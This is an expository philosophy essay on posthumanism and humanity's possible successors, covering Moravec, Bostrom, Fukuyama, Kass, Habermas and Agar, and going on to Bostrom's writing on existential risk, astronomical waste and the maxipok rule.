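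Bernal answered the complaint that all this seems pointless by saying that an educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilisation a worthy result of his efforts either. People change as they achieve what they want, and then they want something new. This is a fair answer to someone who assumes human desires are fixed. But it also makes the successors' satisfaction with their lives weak evidence that the change was an improvement, since the change would have produced the desires by which they judged it.

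Olaf Stapledon, a philosopher and novelist, was more doubtful about brains without bodies. He acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to a later novel, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years. The Third Men build the Fourth, enormous brains that occupy towers 40 feet across. The brains enslave their makers, as Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* recounts. They eventually realise that pure intellect has cut them off from much that is valuable, so they design the Fifth Men to have both powerful minds and bodies. The story suggests that a being can greatly exceed humans in one capacity and still have a poorer life.

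### Machines as offspring

For Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon, the line of descent began with altered humans. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended it to machines that had never been human. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it, and he welcomed the prospect. One can reconstruct his argument as four premises:

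- Pattern: a person is the pattern and process in their head and body, and the material that supports it is dispensable.
- Capacity: machines can support such patterns, and machine minds will in time far surpass human ones.
- Competition: minds that far surpass human ones will displace humans.
- Offspring: the minds that humanity builds are its children. They will inherit what is valuable in it, and people have reason to be glad of their success, as parents are.

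He concluded that displacement would continue humanity's story rather than end it.

Even if the competition premise correctly predicts what will happen, nobody has to welcome it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political theorist Charles T. Rubin criticises Moravec and recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity. The pattern premise seems to let individuals survive by moving their minds into machines, but Moravec did not expect this to last. In a passage Rubin quotes, Moravec wrote that immortals would have to "die bit by bit", replacing parts of themselves to keep up with competitors, until their present memories and interests lay in a dusty archive. He thought the main benefit of uploading was to soothe people's feelings for a while.

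The case for welcoming displacement therefore depends on the offspring premise. Moravec supported it by saying that little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us and would find it useful to do so. But remembering something is different from carrying it on. A historian can know a religion thoroughly without practising it, and successors could keep perfect records of human friendship without forming friendships themselves.

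Rubin doubts that much of humanity would be passed on. Natural evolution builds new structures on top of old ones, which is why some people believe a "reptilian brain" persists in humans. Beings who designed themselves could remove whatever they had no use for. Even the wishes that make the machine future attractive, such as perfect health or endless life, come from biological limits the machines would not have. And since human morality developed to suit human nature, he sees no reason to expect the machines to treat their makers as parents rather than prey.

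This is an objection to assuming that the inheritance will take place. If builders could ensure that artificial minds were conscious and cared about things humans recognise as worthwhile, the comparison with children would be much stronger, although most parents do not hope for children who will usurp them.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used the same comparison in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He answered that they would, "but they will be our children". He stressed how little a human mind can hold. If a person learned two bits a second for twelve hours a day, they would have about three billion bits after a century, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky also believed that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to make sure this work is not wasted. But those creatures were not working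 towards anything, so it is unclear how humanity could fail them by staying as it is.

### Bostrom's case for posthuman lives

Moravec and Minsky said little about whether a successor would find its own life worth living. Bostrom (2008) starts with that question in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He counts a being as posthuman if at least one of three general capacities greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. The capacities are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (including the appreciation of music or humour) and emotion (enjoying life and responding appropriately to it).

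He argues that some possible posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people alive now to become posthuman. But he accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside whether the technology is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

Bostrom's evidence comes mainly from what people already want. They buy safer cars, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work, all to stay alive and healthy. Old age does not seem to remove this wish. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom thinks that if most healthy 90-year-olds want another year, this is evidence against the claim that it would be better for them to die at 90. The same reasoning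 applies at any age.

People's answers to abstract questions are less favourable. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answer the abstract question with attitudes their culture approves of. A simpler explanation is that respondents were told to answer the first question according to their own expectations of old age, whereas the second described a way of life that suggests good health. Both questions concerned a few extra decades. Bostrom calculates in *The Future of Humanity* that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, a lifespan nobody has experienced.

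He argues that further cognitive improvement does not seem to become less valuable as people get better. A hundred dollars matters much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but musically gifted people are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. He thinks it would be odd if every gain within the human range were rewarding and every gain beyond it worthless. He admits that gifted people may have started out with a stronger desire for musical ability, which would explain both their skill and their eagerness. Emotional improvement is harder to define, and his examples are the efforts people make to overcome hatred, phobias and despair.

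The general argument is that a capacity is good in the degrees we know, so a much greater degree could be very good. This inference can fail. A somewhat better memory is useful, but a person who could forget nothing might find it hard to recover from grief. Bostrom recognises that it is not obvious how much forgetting is desirable, and he calls the whole argument defeasible. The argument makes his first thesis plausible, since that thesis requires only some posthuman lives to be good. It does not show how likely a real transformation would be to produce such a life.

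Bostrom also has an argument that does not rely on extending familiar goods. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and a young child cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Humans may be just as unable to understand some of the things posthumans would value. If a sage from a tribe that had always lived in one narrow valley climbed the ridge and saw plains, forests and the sea, he would not yet have found anything valuable there, but it would be strange if everything worth having were in the valley. Bostrom thinks the same about the vast range of lives that posthuman capacities would make possible. The size of that range is an equally good reason to expect terrible things in it, including kinds of suffering that no human can imagine, so anyone deciding whether to become posthuman would want to know how well people could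 choose among those lives.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that humans can have reason to pursue these values even if they cannot imagine them. It uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A person can therefore already value something they have never heard of, and seeking posthuman goods does not require giving up human ideals. Some of those ideals may be fully achievable only by beings with capacities humans lack.

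Bernal's remark about changing desires creates a difficulty here. A person would need a different brain to feel an emotion that no human brain can produce, and might then approve of the emotion only because of how somebody had built that brain. Adults who value romantic love are in a better position because they remember childhood and can compare. A posthuman who had changed slowly and kept their memories could do the same, which is one reason Bostrom prefers careful, incremental exploration.

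*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) presents the case as a letter from a possible future self who asks the reader to bring it into existence. The future self urges three transformations: securing life against ageing and disease, expanding cognition, and elevating well-being. It cannot describe its happiness, but says this compares to the reader's best moment as the sun compares to the word "sun" written in yellow ink. It adds that the transformation can be as gradual as growing up. It also warns people to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right, because every emotion has a function.

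### The case against becoming posthuman

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls people who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature "bioconservatives", and names Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass among them. Their objections are quite different from one another, as are those of Jürgen Habermas and Nicholas Agar.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, is mainly concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genes rather than environment. He argues that equal rights depend on people sharing an essential human quality despite differences in skin colour, intelligence or class. He calls this quality Factor X and says it belongs to the whole human being rather than to reason, language, emotion or any other single trait. He therefore thinks nobody can safely improve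 one part of that whole, especially since good traits depend on bad ones. People who never felt jealousy, for example, might not feel love either. He also warns that if some people become superior, they may claim superior rights.

Bernal's ten per cent, who might keep everyone else in a zoo, are what Fukuyama fears. But Fukuyama's argument does not show that their lives would be bad, and its political conclusion depends on how people justify equality. Human beings already differ greatly in intelligence and strength, and most societies no longer regard this as a reason for unequal rights. Bostrom prefers a concept of dignity that includes posthumans as well as humans. This would give the two groups equal status in principle, though it could not guarantee that the stronger group would respect the weaker group's status.

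Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that people would lose by living much longer, because knowing that our time is short makes us serious about using it, and only mortal beings can show courage by risking their lives. In an earlier essay on cloning, he also suggested that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot put into arguments. Haldane had written in 1924 that nearly every biological invention seems "indecent and unnatural" to people who first hear of it. If so, repugnance is not enough to condemn a new technology, because people would have felt it about many things they now consider harmless.

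Kass's argument from mortality is strongest against literal immortality. A person who lived for a thousand years would still die, know it, and be able to risk their life for someone else. Bostrom adds that a posthuman could be vulnerable, dependent and limited in other ways. Whether people would waste time if they had ten times as much of it is a factual question. Twenty-year-olds have far more time left than seventy-year-olds but do not obviously take life less seriously.

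In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003 in English), the German philosopher Habermas objects to parents selecting genetic traits to improve a child, because of the relation this creates between designer and child. He argues that children can later question and reject their upbringing, but not their genes in the same way. If they know that someone chose those genes to fit a plan, they may be unable to see their lives as entirely their own making. They also can never reverse the unequal relation with their designers. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because one may assume that the child would consent.

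A common reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses their own genes, so a designed child is no less free than any other. He can answer that genes received by chance don't reflect anyone's intentions. His objection hardly applies to adults who decide to enhance themselves, the case Bostrom discusses. It is strongest for artificial minds, since designers might choose their desires as well as their abilities. But the objection is to how such beings come to exist, and their lives might still be excellent.

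Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, offers the most direct reply to Bostrom. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He argues that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another, a view he calls species-relativism. He can therefore grant that posthuman lives would be excellent for posthumans, while maintaining that humans who became posthuman would give up what is valuable to them as humans for things that have value only for a different kind of being.

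Suppose a father is devoted to teaching his daughter the piano. If he becomes able to compose and perform music far beyond human comprehension, her progress may bore him. On Bostrom's view, he has exchanged one good for a greater one. Agar would say that the two goods share no scale on which one is greater, and that the father, while still human, has reason not to become someone who cannot enjoy these lessons. Bostrom doubts that the loss is inevitable, since people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. If he is right, people may be able to gain posthuman goods without losing human ones, though this is less plausible the more radical the enhancement.

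Agar's argument has two remaining problems. The first is that a being's species only loosely determines what it can value. A group of humans that could no longer interbreed with the rest might still love music and their children, while humans of the same species disagree about nearly everything. The second is that his argument concerns people who transform themselves. A child who was posthuman from birth would give up nothing, so if each generation were slightly more enhanced than the last, humanity could disappear without anyone having given up what they valued for something alien to them. Those who regret such a replacement need a reason to care whether human values survive after everyone who holds them is dead.

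### Better, but not better for us

Agar's point about exchange raises a question about identity, because a life can be better without being better for the person who is supposed to benefit from it. Bostrom illustrates this with an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, and the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may agree that Haydn's life is better than his own by every standard he accepts, but it does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. If he lost all his memories, aims and character traits and acquired Haydn's, then on many theories Bloggs would cease to exist and someone else would get the better life.

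The dispute is over whether becoming posthuman resembles this case. Bostrom thinks it need not, and describes a transformation that would preserve identity as far as possible. The changes would add capacities without removing old ones, happen gradually over a long time, and make sense as part of the person's life story. The person would choose each step freely and competently, would still be able to use their old abilities, and would keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. He does not think all these conditions are necessary, since people survive migration, religious conversion and career changes without meeting them.

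The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not preserve a person's identity for that long. Bostrom answers that some projects could take centuries and that enhanced memory would strengthen the connections between earlier and later life. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up, because adults cannot remember what early childhood was like and small children have no plans for their forties.

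Bostrom mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An infant changes at least as much in becoming an adult as an adult might in becoming posthuman, and we think it would be a misfortune for the infant not to change. If everyone normally became posthuman, he argues, we would consider failing to do so a misfortune too. Rubin uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. He argues that we have only other people's word that the baby in the photograph is us, so the link between a person and a machine successor would be equally tenuous. Agar could reply to Bostrom that if normal development determines whether a failure to change is a misfortune, then remaining human is not a misfortune for members of a species that normally remains human.

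Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a way between these positions. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which can hold even where identity does not. Connectedness comes in degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person cares about their future in proportion to how much of their present psychology will remain in it, and that a stretch of ordinary life has a welfare of 50 and the same stretch of posthuman life has a welfare of 80. If 90 per cent of the person's psychology would survive ordinary ageing, the ordinary future is worth 45 to them now. The posthuman future is worth more than that only if more than about 56 per cent would survive the transformation. On this view, a person could reasonably refuse a posthuman life while accepting that it would be better, and a slow transformation could be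 worth accepting even if a sudden one was not.

Uploading adds a different kind of risk. Agar argues that nobody can be sure a computer copy of a mind would be conscious. If it were not, someone who destroyed their brain to make the copy would have died. Even if it were, the gain might be fairly small, because medicine would probably already have given biological people long and healthy lives by the time uploading was possible. He concludes that refusing to upload is rational. The argument is weaker for a dying patient, who has little to lose.

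None of this applies directly to new beings. Bostrom notes that we may favour future people being posthuman because their lives would be more worthwhile, whether or not any of us could become posthuman. On the total view, it makes no difference who lives the better lives. Someone who favours replacement for this reason does not need the theory of uploading or of gradual change, but also cannot present replacement as a benefit to the people replaced, as Moravec's talk of immortality seemed to do. The argument also does not address whether people may be partial to their own species.

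### Insight or attachment to the status quo

People who reject posthuman lives may have noticed something valuable about human ones. They may also prefer what they are used to, just as people often demand much more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, one should ask them whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is at or near the best possible, and they have to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo.

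Someone who opposes extending healthy life from about 80 years to 160 might say that people would become bored and stop taking life seriously. If a shorter life is a more serious one, this reasoning seems to imply that it would be better to shorten healthy life to 40 years, which hardly anyone believes. The opponent has to explain why 80 years is better than both 40 and 160.

Bostrom and Ord allow several kinds of explanation:

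- Evolution may have adjusted the quantity to its best level. This is a good reason not to change body temperature by several degrees in either direction. It is a poor one for lifespan, because natural selection favours genes that spread, and did so in conditions very unlike the present.
- The change itself may be costly. Pensions, careers and the promotion of younger people would all need rearranging, but these costs would fall mostly on the first generations, while any benefits could continue for much longer.
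- The results may be unpredictable. This supports caution and small trials, though unknown effects could be good as well as bad.
- People may have reasons to care about those who exist now that do not extend to those who would take their place. This matters if the proposal is to create long-lived successors, and much less if it is to treat the living.

They also devised a second version that takes the cost of change into account. Suppose a new virus is about to speed up ageing and reduce healthy life to 40 years. Doctors develop a permanent treatment that keeps it at 80. Years later the virus dies out, and doctors realise that the treatment will now let people live to 160. Should everyone take a drug to bring healthy life back to 80? Someone who finds this absurd has trouble explaining why it would be bad to extend healthy life from 80 to 160 years if there had been no virus. The costs of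 adjusting to longer lives are the same in both cases, which differ only in what will happen if nobody acts.

An opponent could consistently say that people should take the drug. Kass might say so if he is convinced that very long lives are shallow. His answer would show that he believes his own argument, and one would then have to assess that argument on its merits.

The test is less useful for choosing between humans and posthumans, because being human isn't a single quantity that can be raised or lowered, as lifespan is. One could test memory, intelligence and cheerfulness separately, but a series of improvements in each might still produce a being who no longer cared about anything its predecessor had loved. Agar can therefore accept that longer life, better memory and greater intelligence are improvements up to a point, and object to going further because people would lose their connection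 with the goods they already have. His objection may reflect attachment to the status quo, but so does a parent's refusal to exchange their child for a more talented one, which few people would consider a mistake.

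## Bostrom makes potential the priority, 2002 to 2013

In the same years that Bostrom argued posthuman lives could be very good, he also argued that preserving the chance of such a future should take precedence over most other moral aims. He made this case in *Existential Risks* (2002), *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Sagan and Parfit had already explained why extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Bostrom described ways humanity could lose the same future without dying out, estimated the size of that future on a cosmic scale, and derived a rule for action from the result.

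### The definition of existential risk

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Having your car stolen is a personal and endurable risk, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. If one came about, it would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

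Bostrom counts a life sentence or severe brain damage, as well as death, as a terminal outcome for one person, because these take away most of what the person could have done with their life. The second half of the definition applies the same idea to humanity. A conventional world war or ten years of Nazi-style rule would be horrible, but neither is existential if humanity can recover. A stable world government that permanently stopped all progress could be existential even if it never killed anyone.

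Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2013, he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. An informal poll, mainly of academic experts, gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. He admitted that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment, but his argument does not depend heavily on them, because it concerns the value of slightly reducing the risk, whatever its present level.

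### The assumptions and the arithmetic

The 2013 paper starts from a simplified theory of value:

- People's lives usually have significant positive value.
- The value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- The value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when the person lives, or on whether they already exist.

Together these amount to a simple version of the total view. Narveson would reject the last clause. Bostrom does not argue for it, but sets aside disputes about the foundations of value and says one could relax the assumptions.

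Bostrom's most cautious estimate leaves out space travel and artificial minds. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which he describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

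In 2003, Bostrom had claimed that this kind of conclusion survives some changes to the theory. It would still hold if relationships, character or beauty were valuable as well as happiness, or if some goods, such as diversity, grew more slowly than the population. He also thought it allowed some discounting of future goods, but it allows very little. If welfare is discounted by one per cent a year, a constant population of a billion, however long it lasts, counts for only as much as 100 undiscounted years. The 10¹⁶ lives then count as a billion, and cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth ten lives instead of 100 million.

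The potential becomes much larger if humanity's descendants leave Earth, and larger again if they are software:

| Who lives in the future | Years of life | Lives of about 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Computer emulations of human brains throughout the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

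For the second row, Bostrom assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. For the third, he assumes that a star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over the five billion years an average star lasts, those minds would have 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience, more than all the biological humans in the second row combined.

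Bostrom then gives the largest estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considers a reduction in risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The steps are:

1. 10⁵² lives × 1 per cent = 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
2. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
3. 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

But Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰. His figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers noticed this in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether he was using "billion" in the old British sense of a million million. In that case the inputs would give 10²⁴ lives and his stated figure would be 10²⁶, so the two still wouldn't match.

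The slip does not affect his conclusion, because either figure is far greater than a billion lives. With the correct product, the tiny reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion people as long as one's credence in the estimate of 10⁵² lives is above 10⁻²³. With his stated product, the threshold would be 10⁻¹³. The slip would matter only to someone whose credence lies between these two numbers, and nobody can tell whether theirs does. It is more doubtful whether anyone should act on the product of an enormous value and a minute probability at all. Bostrom calls this an unresolved issue in a note, and later critics made it a central objection, along with doubts that humanity would last so long.

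He also concludes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than for the lives themselves. Even the best ordinary good deed would then matter mainly for its side effects, which are much harder to predict.

### Why safety comes before speed

In 2003, Bostrom set out why figures this large might seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. His example was the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. With 10¹³ stars and 10²⁵ minds around each, it could support 10³⁸ lives a century. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses nearly 10²⁹ potential lives. If biological humans settled it instead, ten billion to a star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second. The "astronomical waste" in his title is this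 loss from delay, although later writers often use the phrase for a failure to settle space at all, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

However, a delay loses only a tiny share of the future, whereas a catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He does not show his calculation, but it can be reconstructed. If the resources would support life for T years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of d years loses d/T of the total value, and reducing risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when d is T/100, which is ten million years if T is a billion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figure would be higher.

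The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, so safety matters more than speed whether the future is populated by software or by people. If T is a billion years, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces existential risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that, for standard utilitarians, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

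In 2002, Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons, and accelerating those that protect against them, such as vaccines and sensors. He did not conclude that all technology should slow down, because humanity would lose the same future if it never developed advanced technology. He even thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and he believed humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually.

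The ranking changes for someone who gives weight only to people who exist now. If none of them will live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. Bostrom considers this roughly comparable to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be "very important but not completely dominating". But he also thinks we should put the chance that some people alive today will benefit from space settlement at no less than about 1 per cent, since researchers might learn to stop ageing. In that case, those people could lose billions of years of life through extinction, or by dying of old age before the technology arrives.

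In 2002, Bostrom put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, which was nearly 1 per cent of the world's population at the time. If everyone who survived until the technology arrived would benefit equally, a year's delay would deprive about as many people of the benefit as an extra percentage point of extinction risk would in expectation. Someone concerned only with the present population should therefore wait about one year to avoid that percentage point, while the total utilitarian should wait ten million years.

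### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom named the four categories in his first classification bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, partly after a poem by T. S. Eliot. Bangs are sudden extinctions. He defined the other three in terms of posthumanity, a society of posthumans. In a crunch, humanity survives but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, it reaches only a very narrow band of the desirable kinds of posthumanity. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value.

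In 2013, Bostrom used technological maturity instead, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. The four classes are now:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. For example, a terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for months and then kills everyone.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A nuclear war might destroy civilisation, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the coal and oil that were easy to extract.
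- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved and that nobody can put right. For example, rival factions might burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom thinks that we can do nothing about this now except give a mature civilisation a good start.

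Humanity's end when the universe runs out of usable energy belongs to none of the four. He calls it an existential success if humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then.

Anyone can identify extinction and stagnation without making a value judgment, but flawed realisation and ruination depend on what is valuable. Suppose people built a peaceful and happy society, stopped developing technology well short of maturity, and lived like that for hundreds of millions of years. By Bostrom's definition this would be stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, although Kass or Fukuyama might consider it a triumph. Bostrom accepts that a catastrophe in his sense is not bad by definition, but he would still regard this one as an enormous loss, because a mature civilisation could create far more good lives and would not have to end when the Earth became uninhabitable.

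The classes also offer little guidance on prevention. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024), Liu, Lauta and Maas broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. They object that he distinguishes risks by impact and scope but not by source or complexity, and that researchers have concentrated on single events that could kill everyone. They propose looking at vulnerabilities in society as well as hazards. Public distrust of the authorities, for instance, would not end humanity by itself, but it could cause humanity to die out in a pandemic it would otherwise have survived.

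### Where successors come in

Bostrom equates humanity with Earth-originating intelligent life, meaning any life from Earth capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. People might change until they could no longer interbreed with present humans, and this could be very desirable, depending on what they became. He adds that permanently ruling out any such change to human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

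The word "may" matters because, on his theory, a ban would be catastrophic only if the best futures for unaltered humans were much worse than the best posthuman ones, which Agar and others dispute. The cosmic estimates leave less doubt that the gap is large. A universe full of biological humans contains 10³⁴ years of life, one part in 10²⁰ of what emulated minds could have. If those estimates are right and value simply adds up, people who settled every habitable planet but refused to create software minds would have lost almost all of humanity's potential, and their civilisation would be a flawed realisation however happy they were. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt that value simply adds up.

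Most of the potential in the largest estimate therefore belongs to successors, but the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth would be enough to make the case for preventing extinction. Someone who thinks computers can never be conscious can reject the third row of the table and still accept that reducing existential risk should take priority.

Successors do not guarantee a good future either. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a civilisation in which machines have replaced biological intelligence but are not conscious. It might be very rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth. He also mentions futures with too little consciousness, futures whose minds are much less happy than they could have been, and futures that are full of very happy minds but lack some other crucial ingredient. The last example shows he does not assume that happiness is all that matters.

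In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom describes how such a future could come about without anyone choosing it. Uploads and artificial minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans. Some, which he calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on things that are valuable but unproductive, such as play. Others would spend everything on growth and gradually come to own a larger share of the universe. Unless somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists might disappear. The activities that succeeded might not involve consciousness.

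Moravec welcomed such a competition because he saw the winners as humanity's children. But the competition favours whatever spreads most efficiently, and that may include nothing humans care about. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A singleton could tax the efficient replicators and protect the hobbyists.

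If conscious machines with excellent lives killed every human and went on to fill the universe with art and science, this might not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's 2013 definitions, because intelligent life from Earth would survive and realise much of its potential. In 2002, he had suggested that a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable might be that people alive today are in it. That would change the verdict, but he did not try to settle whether it is true. If it isn't, the killing would still be monstrous, but the explanation would have to be the victims' rights and interests rather than lost potential.

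### Maxipok

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The 2002 version applied to "moral action". In 2013 he limited it to impersonal moral action, which leaves people free to act for the sake of their families or to keep their promises. In both papers he says the rule is "at best" a rule of thumb and not absolutely valid, because there are other moral aims. He meant it to direct limited altruism towards the projects that do the most good rather than those that merely feel good.

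Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Physicists cannot rule out that a bubble of altered vacuum is already on its way from a distant galaxy and will destroy the Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore part of the worst case whatever anyone does, so under maximin everyone should do whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom notes would mean partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it ranks actions by the probability of an acceptable outcome, regardless of how bad the worst outcome would be.

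Maxipok also ignores differences between acceptable outcomes, which makes it much easier to apply than maximising expected value. Ignoring them does no harm if all the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good, or if nobody can now influence which one comes about. Later critics of maxipok deny that either condition holds.

In 2002 Bostrom argued that the concern behind this heavily qualified rule could justify using force against a country that had not attacked anyone. He described a case in which a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost any structure atom by atom, and the plans for a device that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, and one country refuses to accept controls. If persuasion failed, he wrote, other states would have a responsibility to use force. He added that they should use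 no more force than necessary and that it might be appropriate to compensate the country's people.

In the example, inaction would very probably lead to catastrophe, but real governments would seldom know this. In 2013, Bostrom warned that people could exploit speculative fears to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that badly designed precautions could increase existential risk overall. Someone who follows maxipok therefore has a reason to distrust arguments for emergency measures made in its name.

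### Keeping options open

Bostrom's other main argument starts from the possibility that our present theories of value are confused and that we may be unable even to imagine the best futures. If so, he argues, it is very important to preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. He hopes for a later humanity with much better judgment, better cooperation, greater resources and uncorrupted values. That humanity could decide what to do with the future, but only if no existential catastrophe happens first.

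To illustrate the danger of deciding too early, Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal to them but was dismally flawed.

Humanity can change while keeping its options open. Bostrom thinks it should aim for a trajectory that leads to a lasting and desirable state, even if this makes its condition less stable for a while. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it should keep enough thrust to reach space.

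This argument can appeal to people who don't accept the total view, and even to some who suspect extinction would be better. Survivors can still choose extinction later, but nobody can reverse it. In a note, Bostrom writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" in case it decided, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end was preferable. A pessimist such as Benatar could answer that people will suffer while they deliberate, and that an option has no value if nobody would ever use it. The argument assumes that later generations will be wiser than us and will act on what they learn.

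The argument also applies to posthuman successors. A permanent ban on changing human nature would close off futures that might turn out to be the best. Handing the world over to artificial minds could be just as irreversible, and especially reckless if nobody knew whether those minds were conscious. Someone who takes the argument seriously would want to keep both a human and a posthuman future possible while they remained uncertain.

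Bostrom's simplest proposal for dealing with moral uncertainty gives little help with posthumans. If we are unsure whether a loss of biodiversity would be bad in itself, but sure that it would not be good, he argues that we have reason to prevent it. But some people expect posthumans to bring a great improvement and others a great loss, so we cannot exclude either possibility. He acknowledges that how to act under moral uncertainty in general is an open question.

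### Importance or priority?

So far, only the aggregative argument implies that existential risk should come before almost everything else. Bostrom also claims support from theories that do not add up lives. He quotes at length from the philosopher Robert Adams's *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a critical review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit had concluded that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal. Adams preferred to start from a commitment to the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that the human race generally shares.

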